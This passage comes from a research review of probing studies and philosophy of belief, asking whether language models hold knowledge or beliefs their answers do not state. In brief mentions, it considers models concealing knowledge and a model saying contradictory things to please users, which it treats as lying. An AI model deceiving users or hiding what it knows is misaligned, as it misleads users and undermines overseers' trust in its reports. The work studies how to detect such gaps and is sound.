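Whether the YES-only model has hidden knowledge therefore depends on whether its internal knowledge is compared with its written answers or with its token probabilities. The written answers don't show what it knows, but the margin comes from token probabilities, so Gekhman and colleagues would count most of its knowledge as external. The offset doesn't look like deliberate concealment either, because a version of the model without the later training that rewards acceptable answers also said YES almost every time.

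However, a shifted threshold cannot explain the result in *Inside-Out*, because K, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. If that gap is real, it comes from a readout that ranks the answers badly or from something the probe adds.

The probe's signal is also not purely logical validity. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.817, presumably because many altered conclusions sound implausible on their own. The best evidence that the premises matter comes from false conclusions that keep the same words but swap who does what to whom. For these, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

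Such controls are harder when a model writes freely. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, a classifier using ten visible features of the answer, such as length and format, matched or beat the probes.

### Planted errors

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, studied whether models register an error in text they are continuing. They gave arithmetic problems with two to four steps to five small models, one of them a version that reasons at length. In some problems they replaced an earlier result with a wrong one, for instance by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. Linear probes distinguished altered from unaltered problems with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. Yet the four models that answered without extended reasoning each gave 258 replies and expressed no doubt in any of them.

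If this is knowledge, it is knowledge that something earlier is wrong, not of the right final answer. On the altered problems, the same probes could not predict whether the error would make the final answer wrong (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). This does not show that the models ignored the error, because the probe scores were near their maximum on every altered problem and so could not separate the problems where the model recovered from those where it did not.

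Goel and colleagues also trained probes on four kinds of error and tested them on the fifth. The AUROC was above 0.91 whichever kind was left out, so the probes detect more than features specific to one kind of error. But probes on the last token's state already reached an AUROC of about 0.9 after a single layer, which seems early for a model to have checked a calculation. Part of the signal may come from numbers that are unusual in their context.

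In another experiment, a model recalculated the suspect step before continuing. The share of altered problems that the probe flagged fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, without a corresponding gain in accuracy. Goel and colleagues take this to suggest that the direction they found may not cause the wrong answers, and they claim only that the error is decodable. However, the test could hardly have shown a large gain in accuracy, because the planted errors had lowered it by only 4 to 8 points.

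### What forecasters leave unsaid

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's forecast of a news event would be right. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% were right only 70% of the time.

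But the two scores separated right from wrong forecasts equally well (AUROC 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence). The probe's advantage comes from its scale, which it learned from forecasts labelled right or wrong. Someone with the same labels could correct the stated confidence without looking inside the model. A related test on mathematics used a model trained to state calibrated confidence. There, stated confidence corrected in this way had a slightly lower error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

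The evidence for unstated information is stronger where the probe also ranks answers better than stated confidence does. For GLM-4.5-Air, another model that made forecasts, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence. The probe kept a clear advantage after Sarfati and colleagues excluded replies whose reasoning mentioned a probability. For a smaller model of the same family, the remaining advantage could have been due to chance.

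Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger forecaster answer without reasoning first. When it was wrong, the correct answer was usually missing from the candidates that its token probabilities suggested, and the researchers call such errors genuine ignorance. If *Inside-Out* is right, the model may not be ignorant in these cases, since a probe may rank first an answer that the model almost never produces. Still, few people would say that anyone knows the outcome of an undecided election, so a forecaster can at most know how reliable its forecast is.

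### Whether the probe does the work

The main objection to claims of hidden knowledge is that the trained probe may supply the last step of the inference. A library may hold one book with the right date of a battle and another with a wrong date. A historian who has learned which kind of book to trust can find the right date there, but the knowledge is then the historian's, not the library's.

Even a linear probe could play the historian's part. Suppose a model's state for each possible answer contains two numbers, one for how strongly the answer is associated with the question's words and one for how common the answer is in general. For "BMW" they are 5 and 4.5, and for "Volvo Buses" they are 3 and 1. The model writes the answer with the stronger association, "BMW". A probe trained on other questions learns to subtract the second number from the first. This gives 0.5 for "BMW" and 2 for "Volvo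 Buses", so the probe chooses "Volvo Buses". If nothing in the model performs this subtraction, the judgement that "Volvo Buses" is the better answer first appears in the probe, and any knowledge of the answer belongs to the model and probe together.

One reply is that a simple probe is too simple to store the facts itself. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on different facts from the ones they tested it on, so it could not have learned from its labels who makes the Volvo B58. This shows that the relevant information came from the model, but not that the model had drawn the conclusion, since even a very simple probe can subtract and could have reached the conclusion that way.

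Better evidence comes from methods without a trained probe. The margin that Villuri and colleagues used requires no training, and they could set its threshold without labels, given only that half of the conclusions were valid. Accuracy again reached 81%. In *Inside-Out*, P(True), the model's own judgement of whether a proposed answer is correct, ranked answers better in every setting than the probability of producing them. A model that accepts a right answer it would rarely write is like a person who recognises a name she could not recall, and this recognition does not depend on a separate classifier.

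If a probe learns to recognize correct answers on some questions and then succeeds on very different ones, it is less likely to have learned a rule that suits only its training data. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on questions the model answered correctly, and it still worked on questions the model got wrong. But both sets of questions were of the same four types.

The evidence is weaker across more varied tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scores were above 0.5, but the researchers also counted a reversed ranking as transfer, so no score could fall below 0.5. More importantly, the probes rarely did better than a score based on the model's output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that required similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. They conclude that models encode truthfulness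 in several skill-specific ways, not in one universal way. Even perfect transfer would not answer the objection if the same subtraction worked on every dataset.

A successful intervention would answer it more directly. If one fixed change to the hidden states made a model correctly answer many questions it had previously got wrong, the change itself could not contain all those answers, so the model would have to supply them and turn them into output. Villuri and colleagues report that Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) have begun to intervene in this way on multiple-choice questions, by aligning the parts of the hidden states that carry knowledge with the parts that carry the prediction.

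Villuri and colleagues changed the prompt rather than the hidden states. When they added four worked examples, the average margin moved almost exactly to the threshold, and the small model answered about 82% of the questions correctly. The margin's AUROC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, which suggests that the model already had most of the information and that the examples gave it a better cut-off rather than teaching it the task. This is the best evidence in these studies that a model can use information it had not been stating, and that information was already visible in the token probabilities.

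### From knowledge to belief

Knowledge also provides what Hofweber and colleagues call the easiest argument that language models have beliefs. They argue that models know things because they reliably answer many questions correctly, such as what the capital of France is, and that to know something is to believe it.

Hofweber and colleagues find this too simple, because people can learn about the world from something that knows nothing about it. They can learn what a word means from a dictionary, or which animals have passed from tracks in the snow. A model may likewise contain information from which its users gain knowledge, without having that knowledge itself. To show that a model knows something, one must therefore also show that it believes it. The argument leaves open whether models have beliefs, and Hofweber and colleagues go on to look for belief in the standards that a model's states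 have to meet.

The argument is even weaker for hidden knowledge. Its first premise relies on correct answers, but here the model's answers are wrong. A researcher could replace that premise with one based on a probe's success, but "to know is to believe" is plausible only for knowledge in the ordinary sense, not for whatever a linear probe can predict.

A few philosophers deny that knowledge requires belief. Their standard case is a nervous pupil who once learned the date of a battle and now gives it correctly, but is convinced that he is guessing. He seems to know the date without believing it. On this view, a model could know something without believing it, but we could no longer infer that it believes something because it knows it. The case also fits hidden knowledge poorly, because people credit the pupil with knowledge based on his correct answer, which a model with hidden knowledge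 does not give.

When asked about the bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. If this output expresses a belief, then a model that also believed the answer to be "Volvo Buses" would hold conflicting beliefs, as people sometimes do. For example, a man may sincerely say that a bridge is safe but still take the long way round, and the detour is a reason to think he also believes the bridge is dangerous. To make a similar case for Gemma, researchers would have to find something the model does that depends on its ranking "Volvo Buses" first.

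## What a state must do to count as a belief

A man's detour around a bridge is evidence that he believes it is dangerous, but philosophers disagree about why. Some think the belief is a state inside him that causes the detour. Others think that believing the bridge is dangerous is just having a tendency to take detours, warn friends and worry about traffic on it. A probe reads internal states, so what it could reveal about a language model's beliefs depends on which view is right.

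### One probe result under three theories

According to representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, a system believes a claim if it has an inner state that represents the claim and plays the right part in its reasoning and action. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a 2011 estimate that most philosophers of mind probably accept some version of this view.

Dispositionalists identify a belief with a pattern of tendencies. In Robert Stalnaker's version, people believe a claim when they tend to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if that claim and their other beliefs were true. Someone who wants to stay dry and believes it is raining tends to take an umbrella, whatever their internal workings. Eric Schwitzgebel adds tendencies to think and feel, such as being surprised to find the street dry. He counts a being with only part of the usual pattern as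 a borderline believer, so a system that acted and reasoned like a believer but felt nothing would be a borderline case.

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has whatever beliefs the best overall interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. Dennett requires this interpretation to explain the system better than a description of its physics or design would, so thermometers don't count as having beliefs.

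Suppose a probe finds a state in Gemma that marks "Volvo makes the B58" as true, and experiments show that later layers use this state, but the model answers "BMW" when asked who makes the B58. A representationalist would treat the probe's finding as central evidence, because the state is a candidate for the belief itself and researchers could study its role. A dispositionalist would give more weight to the model's answer, and to the fact that it would presumably also tell a bus mechanic to get B58 parts from BMW. For the dispositionalist, the probe would matter mainly as a guide to what the model might do in untested situations.

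Davidson's interpreter works from behaviour alone, so the probe result would not count directly. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with David Lewis's approach, in which an interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes and desires. For Lewis, the probe result would be one physical fact about the model, to weigh against all the others.

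Dispositionalists can find evidence for a belief without looking at any hidden state. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models from four families to choose between two options, for instance two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better in some respect, and the prompt set the goal, such as the best outcome for patients after five years. For each model and theme, they fitted a formula to 4,800 choices:

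log-odds of choosing A = constant + Σ weight × (A's level − B's level)

Suppose the constant is 0, efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety has a weight of 1. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels worse on safety and equal on everything else, the total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The formula then predicts drug B, and safety counts as the attribute behind the choice.

These formulas correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging, the models named symmetry as the most important attribute in only about 0.3% of replies. Because the prompt fixed the goal, a large weight on safety looks more like a belief that safety improves patients' outcomes than like a taste for safe drugs. But the attribute a model named as most important matched the formula's top attribute in only 61.0% of cases. Some of these mismatches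 may be due to errors in the formulas, which also got about a fifth of the choices wrong. If the rest are real, the models' choices fit the belief better than their explanations do, and a dispositionalist might call the models borderline believers.

In some systems the best candidate for a belief is a written note rather than a hidden state. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, programs that combine a language model with a file of notes in plain English. One agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that dispositionalists and interpretationists should say that such an agent has beliefs, and that its believing something consists in having a sentence to that effect in the file. Anyone can read the file without a probe. A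 probe on the language model would find nothing about the party until the program gave the model the relevant note.

Models that answer differently when a user rewords a question are a problem for all three theories. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, and sketch two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a model might have a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to achieve it. The second reply is hard to test from behaviour, because it treats contradictory answers as evidence of lying. The representationalist has an advantage here, because a probe can check whether the model's inner state changes with the wording. If the same state persists while the answers change, the instability probably lies in what the model says, but if the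 state changes too, there may be no stable belief.

### The argument from next-word prediction

Some critics argue that no result of this kind could show a belief, because a language model only predicts words. Murray Shanahan writes that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Emily Bender and colleagues call such a model a "stochastic parrot", which stitches together forms of words without reference to their meaning. The argument runs roughly as follows:

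1. Training rewards a model only for predicting which words follow which.
2. So the mechanisms inside it are not sensitive to whether the words are true.
3. A system that cannot distinguish truth from falsehood has no beliefs.
4. So language models have no beliefs.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue that training a model only to predict words doesn't show that it lacks beliefs. An investor may care only about profit, but she needs beliefs about companies to make one. Similarly, tracking the truth could help a model predict words. A system that multiplies will predict what follows "17 × 24 =" in a textbook better than one that records only which digits are common.

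Levinstein and Herrmann also cite work on evolution describing conditions in which accurate beliefs, or any beliefs, bring no advantage. Some of these conditions may hold in text prediction. For example, on a forum where everyone thinks the moon landings were faked, a model predicts the next post better by tracking what the members think than by tracking what happened in 1969. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore think that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. They do not answer the critics' doubts about whether the things a model tracks can be true or false at all.

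### Truth as the standard for belief

The investor example does not refute Hofweber and colleagues' argument that some models lack beliefs. They grant that a model might build a picture of the world to predict text, but deny that this picture would consist of beliefs.

Their reason is that a false belief is defective. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant is making a mistake, even if the belief makes them more confident in the kitchen, whereas someone who only imagines it is not. In a model trained only to predict text, they argue, a state's only function is to help with prediction. If a simpler but inaccurate picture of the world predicted the text better, it would fully serve that function. Its inaccuracy would not be a defect, so its parts would not be beliefs.

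If human raters reward truthful answers during further training, the model's states may acquire the function of being true, and so may become beliefs. The same could happen if the model receives images from a camera, or if its makers choose the training text because it is true, but text that merely happens to be true would not be enough. Hofweber and colleagues admit that the details are unsettled, since raters, strictly speaking, reward what they believe.

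If having beliefs depends on why a model's training data was chosen, a probe can fail to distinguish a model that has beliefs from one that lacks them. Two teams could train identical models on the same articles in the same order, with one team having chosen the articles for their truth and the other for their length. The models would have the same weights and every probe would give the same scores on both, but on this view only the first could have beliefs. Researchers would have to consult the training records to tell them apart. Representationalists who care only about a state's present role would probably reject this result.

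The argument may also wrongly rule out human beliefs. Human memory and perception evolved because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. By that standard, a false belief that helped them would have no defect, but it would still be mistaken. If human beliefs have truth as their standard because true beliefs usually help people survive, then a model's states could have truth as their standard because true states usually help it predict. Hofweber and colleagues would say that truth is only a means to prediction for the model, but in human evolution it was also only a means to survival and reproduction. Their case against models trained only on text is therefore not conclusive, though it does identify a difference that accuracy doesn't measure, between a state that is usually right and one that is at fault when it is wrong.

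### Four criteria and their reasons

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what a model's internal state must be like for researchers to usefully treat it as a belief. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on it. An economist can offer someone a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it doesn't, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. Their four criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of the state as a belief.

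Accuracy means that the state is mostly right about subjects on which the model ought to have true beliefs. Researchers attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and mostly false beliefs would rarely explain it. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the researcher to someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter first assumes that the speaker is right about whether it is raining or there are chairs in the room, but makes no such assumption about monetary policy.

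A probe's accuracy alone is too weak to show that a state is a belief, because researchers can test accuracy only on claims whose truth they know. They can use "Paris is in France" but not "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". Among settled claims, the true ones are nearly the same as the widely believed ones, or as those that are both true and easy to verify online, so a probe that detects either of those properties instead of truth can score just as well.

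Coherence means that the state is consistent with the logical relations between claims and stays the same when only the wording changes. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The state should also extend to combinations of claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". If two phrasings of the same claim got widely different readings, nobody could say what the model believed. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. For example, they know that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, but not which.

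Coherence alone is also too weak. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that for any claim x and any property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1

A probe could give a claim x the probability that x is both true and widely believed, and give its negation the probability that x is false or not widely believed. The two scores would always add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its negation, but they would not be the probabilities that x is true and that x is false. Testing more combinations of claims would expose this probe, but not every probe that tracks something other than truth. For example, a state could track what is true in a complete and consistent fictional world where Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, and it would obey all the laws of logic. An accuracy test would exclude this state if it included claims on which fiction and fact differ.

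A state is uniform if researchers can read it the same way whatever the subject. A direction that separates true from false claims about cities should do the same for claims about plants. If the direction were reversed for plants, the state would be less uniform, even though it held the same information. Uniformity matters because researchers want to read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answer, and a method that needs new labels for every subject can't do that.

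Use means that the model relies on the state as it would on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then pushes the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model recommends the newspaper instead. This change is better evidence of use than a nonsensical answer would be, because the newspaper is the sensible choice for someone who no longer believes that umbrellas help keep people dry.

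Whether a state counts as a belief depends partly on how the system uses it, because a probe can extract accurate forecasts from a system that believes the opposite. Levinstein and Herrmann describe a man who forecasts share prices accurately by reversing the tips of his uncle, who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle follows his own tips when he buys shares.

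Testing whether a model uses a state is harder for beliefs than for the grammatical states in Harding's examples. An honest adviser and a deceitful one both do better with true beliefs, but the same belief can lead them to say different things. So a researcher who doesn't know a model's aims can't predict exactly how a change of belief should alter its output. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that no comprehensive tests for use exist yet.

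### Deceived models and human brains

An accuracy requirement seems to exclude believers whose information is systematically false. Researchers control a model's training text, so they could teach it falsehoods about everything, as Descartes's demon does to its victim. A person deceived in this way would still have beliefs. It might therefore be better to require that a state be reasonable given the model's evidence.

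Herrmann and Levinstein call this position tenable but less useful, because it is harder to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading much of the internet than to check whether its states are true. They also argue that true beliefs, not merely reasonable ones, lead to success. They accept that reasonableness might be the better criterion for models trained on specially written text.

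If a model learns only from atlases that place Paris in Italy, its false beliefs about Paris explain why it predicts those atlases so well, so the link between truth and success gives no reason to require accuracy in this case. Researchers who wrote the atlases could easily label claims by what the atlases say, and a probe trained on those labels might find a state that meets the other three criteria. Accuracy is therefore best understood as a way to find beliefs in models with good evidence. Once researchers have found the state, they can use it to look for false beliefs, as Herrmann and Levinstein propose.

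Uniformity raises a different problem, because nobody had to check for it before crediting people with beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein note that people explained each other's actions by beliefs and desires long before anyone could look inside a brain. If human brains turned out to record beliefs about faces and beliefs about numbers in quite different ways, few people would conclude that humans lack one kind or the other. Herrmann and Levinstein make the corresponding point that humans are not perfectly coherent but are coherent enough for talk of their beliefs to be useful.

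They reply that uniformity is a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth in a piecemeal way would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. What counts as uniform also depends on the available methods. For example, a model might represent the truth of simple claims in its middle layers and of combinations of those claims in later ones. If researchers found a rule for which layer to look in, they could regard the representation as highly uniform.

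If uniformity means that one decoder works across subjects, a model could become more uniform because someone invented a better decoder, although nothing in the model had changed. That is acceptable if uniformity measures how well researchers can read a model's beliefs, but it would be strange if uniformity determined whether the model had any. A probe that works for cities but fails for plants is therefore a poor general instrument, but its failure is only weak evidence that the model has no beliefs about plants.

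### Content and attitude

People can believe, hope or fear that it is raining, or suppose it for the sake of argument. Philosophers say these states share a content, the proposition that it is raining, and call believing, hoping, fearing and supposing different attitudes to it. Chalmers argues that researchers need to identify both content and attitude. It matters greatly whether a system that represents the outbreak of a war believes that one has broken out or has that as a goal. He proposes "thought logging", a long-term project to record a system's attitudes over time. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and so adopts the move as a goal.

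Existing probes are better at finding propositions than attitudes to them. Chalmers describes a method that combines one probe for names, one for countries, and one that detects which name goes with which country. Together, these probes can use a model's activity to recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. To test whether the model accepts this proposition, researchers could compare the results for "Greg lives in Italy", "Suppose Greg lived in Italy" and "Greg hopes to live in Italy". If the results were the same for all three sentences, the probes would have found the proposition but not the attitude to it.

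A probe trained to separate true from false claims comes closer to detecting an attitude, but that attitude might be supposition rather than belief. The probe might find a state that marks whatever the current text treats as true. On ordinary factual statements, what the text treats as true matches the facts, so the state is accurate. People also try to reason coherently from suppositions, can suppose things about any subject, and use their suppositions to reach conclusions. Such a state could therefore appear to meet all four criteria in a test that uses only factual statements.

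Unlike a belief, a supposition is something people drop when the argument ends. Someone who supposes that it is raining may conclude that the match is off, but afterwards believes only that the match is off if it is raining, and leaves the umbrella at home. A researcher could test for this difference by asking a model to reason from a supposition, then to drop it, and then to give practical advice. Herrmann and Levinstein could answer that their use criterion already excludes supposition, since it requires a role appropriate for belief, but the hard part is specifying that role. Their criteria apply at a single time. The two leave open whether beliefs must also be stable, though they suggest that it may be reasonable to require some stability within a conversation. Supposition is a good reason to require it, since a model can drop a supposition partway through a conversation.

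A state that tracks common opinion is harder to exclude. It would be accurate on settled facts, could cover every subject, and would be very useful for predicting text. Testing for coherence helps somewhat, because common opinion can be incoherent. If one of three people accepts both A and B, another only A, and the third only B, a majority accepts each claim but not both together. On well-known facts, however, nearly everyone accepts both claims together, so the test can't distinguish common opinion from belief.

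The most informative cases are popular errors, such as the saying that lightning never strikes the same place twice. A model could represent that most people accept the saying and use this only to predict what people will write. If the same state also led it to advise a hiker to shelter under a tree that lightning had already struck, the model would be treating common opinion as fact, and the state would look like a false belief about lightning. Herrmann and Levinstein rely on accuracy and use to exclude states like this, but they do not give a specific test for separating a state's role in predicting what people write from its role as a belief about the world.

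Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent from dispositional attitudes. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, but is not judging it true at that moment. He suggests that a neural network's activations encode occurrent attitudes and its weights encode dispositional ones. If so, a probe on hidden states can find at most an occurrent judgement. The prompt may have produced that judgement, just as someone who has never thought about whether Rome is further north than New York may form an opinion only when asked.

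Evidence about dispositional beliefs has to come from many prompts or from the weights. In an experiment Chalmers discusses, researchers changed a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also advised flying to Rome to see the tower, as one would expect if it had a new belief. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. The researchers seem to have changed only part of the pattern that a dispositional belief would produce.

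Grace Helton argues that people ought to change a belief when they have strong evidence against it, and that nobody ought to do what they cannot do. It follows that a system has a belief only if it can revise that belief. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the model can still respond to evidence within a conversation because its activations change. They conclude that, on Helton's account, a model could have occurrent beliefs even if it lacked dispositional ones. For example, it could judge that Paris is the capital of France whenever someone asked, but have no belief about Paris between conversations.

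## Truth directions tested as beliefs

The best-studied candidate for a model's occurrent beliefs is a truth direction, along which the hidden states of true and false statements separate. Studies of truth directions bear on all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), though most were not designed to test them.

### Accuracy and the word "not"

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes one of the earliest results, in which Azaria and Mitchell's classifier judged 71% of statements correctly. Asking a model whether a statement was true, with five worked examples in the prompt, gave the right answer only 53% of the time. The difference suggested that the hidden states held information about truth that was missing from the answers.

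Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA 30b, a model with 60 layers that Meta released in 2023. They then tested it on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true:

| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts, no negated set in training | Negated facts, negated company statements added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
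| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 (last) | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

In the middle column, the probes did worse than chance. In the last column, they were not much better than chance, even though they had been trained on the original versions of the facts in the test and on 550 negated statements about companies. When Levinstein and Herrmann swapped the roles of facts and companies, accuracy was lower in the first column, at 72–77%, and was 57–63% in the last.

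An accuracy of 37% means that the score tends to point the wrong way. *Truth is Universal* offers an explanation in terms of two directions. One separates true from false statements whatever their wording. The other does so for affirmative statements but is reversed for negated ones. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If a probe picks up the first direction with strength g and the second with strength q, then, apart from a constant,

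score = t(g + nq)

For affirmative statements the score is t(g + q), so a probe trained only on these can use either direction. For negated statements the score is t(g − q), which has the wrong sign whenever q is larger than g. Training on both kinds of statement therefore favors the first direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that a linear probe trained this way on one topic also worked on other topics. The negations that Levinstein and Herrmann added made up only about 3% of the training statements, which may be why they helped so little.

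### Whether the probe, the layer or the model is at fault

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that only capable models represent truth consistently across negation. The researchers trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions in eight Llama models. The probes failed on every topic in both versions of Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. Simple and complex probes did about equally well in the stronger models. However, the paper counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as a success, so a probe that scored 0.55 would have passed.

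How well a truth probe generalizes also depends on the layer it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." On new statements of the same kind, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones (AUROC near 0), but those from the middle layers worked well.

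The two directions account for this change. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained the larger share. A probe at layer 7 is therefore very accurate on affirmative statements without measuring truth.

Bao and colleagues probed the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B at layers 12 and 13, where the two directions are about equally strong. Some of the failures they attribute to weaker models could therefore come from probing too early in the network. This cannot explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they probed only late layers. Levinstein and Herrmann also used a much weaker model than recent ones of similar size, so Bao and colleagues' explanation that weaker models cause the failures fits their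 result better.

### What else minimises the CCS loss

Labelled training data restrict a probe to claims that researchers have already settled. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this by training on coherence alone. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two statements, training minimises the average of

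L = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is 0 when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, because that would add 0.25 to the loss for each pair.

The second term of the CCS loss also means that the probe's outputs can't be read as credences. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 add 0.16 to the loss, while 0.99 and 0.01 add 0.0001, so training pushes the outputs towards 0 or 1 even if the model is unsure. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, CCS could at best show which claims a model accepts.

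Burns and colleagues' probes often exceeded 80% accuracy and were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. But accuracy ranged from 84.8% for the best model to 62.1% for GPT-J, the only model tested that predicts text from left to right, as most current chatbots do.

The loss contains no reference to truth. Suppose exactly one statement in every pair has some property, and a probe outputs 1 for that statement and 0 for the other. The outputs add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so the loss is 0, the lowest possible value. Truth is such a property, but so is being what most people believe, as long as most people have an opinion on every question. For "Bats are blind" and "Bats are not blind", a truth probe outputs 0 and 1, a probe for popular belief probably outputs 1 and 0, and both have a loss of 0. Their losses differ only where most people have no opinion, because the probe for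 popular belief then outputs 0 for both statements, which gives a loss of 1.

When each pair consists of a sentence and its negation, exactly one of the two contains no negation, so a CCS probe can also learn to detect negation instead of truth. Most of the probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained on LLaMA 30b seem to have done this. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones. The loss was only 0.009, but accuracy was 55%. Accuracy can't fall below 50% with this method, because the researcher decides afterwards which end of the scale counts as true.

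Burns and colleagues had tried to keep probes from detecting negation by subtracting the average state of each kind of statement, but this did not help in the runs Levinstein and Herrmann report. The probes in those runs had an extra layer of 100 units. Subtracting the averages would have made negation much harder for a linear probe to detect.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that arbitrary features satisfy the consistency conditions of CCS. For example, let h be 1 if a question mentions a city and 0 if it does not. A probe that outputs h for the "yes" statement and 1 − h for the "no" statement has zero loss on every pair, although h has nothing to do with the answer. In their experiments, unsupervised methods found whichever feature was most prominent in the hidden states.

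The proof is about the loss and does not show that a linear probe can read every such feature from a real model. The feature the method finds depends on how the states are laid out. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between paired statements, which is their grammatical form, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues also expect future unsupervised methods to have trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows.

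Conditions on several claims at once would exclude some of these features. One condition in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* is

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ 1

A score for majority opinion breaks this rule when the majority's opinions are incoherent, because it can then give 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

### Conjunctions, disjunctions and questions

Bao and colleagues tested whether probes trained on single statements also work on statements joined by "and" or "or". For Llama-3.1-8B, all four types of probe scored above chance (an AUROC of 0.5) on every topic. They did better with "and" than with "or" for animals, chemical elements and Spanish translations. The truth directions also depend on what the model learned in training. In a version with random weights, probes for statements about animals scored 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained model.

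These results are weaker evidence of coherence than they seem, because a score that doesn't distinguish "and" from "or" can still get a perfect AUROC on each kind of statement. Suppose the score counts the true parts of a two-part statement. True "and" statements score 2 and false ones score 0 or 1, so the AUROC is 1. True "or" statements score 1 or 2 and false ones score 0, so the AUROC is again 1. A better test would mix the two kinds and apply one threshold, because a statement with exactly one true part should count as false with "and" and as true with "or".

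Probes trained on simple statements also carried over to exam questions and trivia. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each trivia question, and 55.3% of the answers were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of them, and 64.1% of those were right. So it accepted about 93% of the right answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones. On the exam questions, including wrong answers in some of the prompt's worked examples made almost no difference, so the probe seems to respond to the last question and answer rather than to how truthful the prompt is overall.

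The same probes also worked on questions about a passage and on summaries of news articles. A faithful summary of a false article is still false, so Bao and colleagues distinguish agreement with a text from factual truth. A direction that responds to both agreement and truth may mark what the current text supports, which would make it closer to supposition than to belief. Poulis and colleagues cite a related finding from *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten and colleagues, 2025) that adding a premise before a claim can change a probe's output for the claim. This finding is also ambiguous between supposition and belief, because someone who trusts the source of a premise would also change their mind about the claim.

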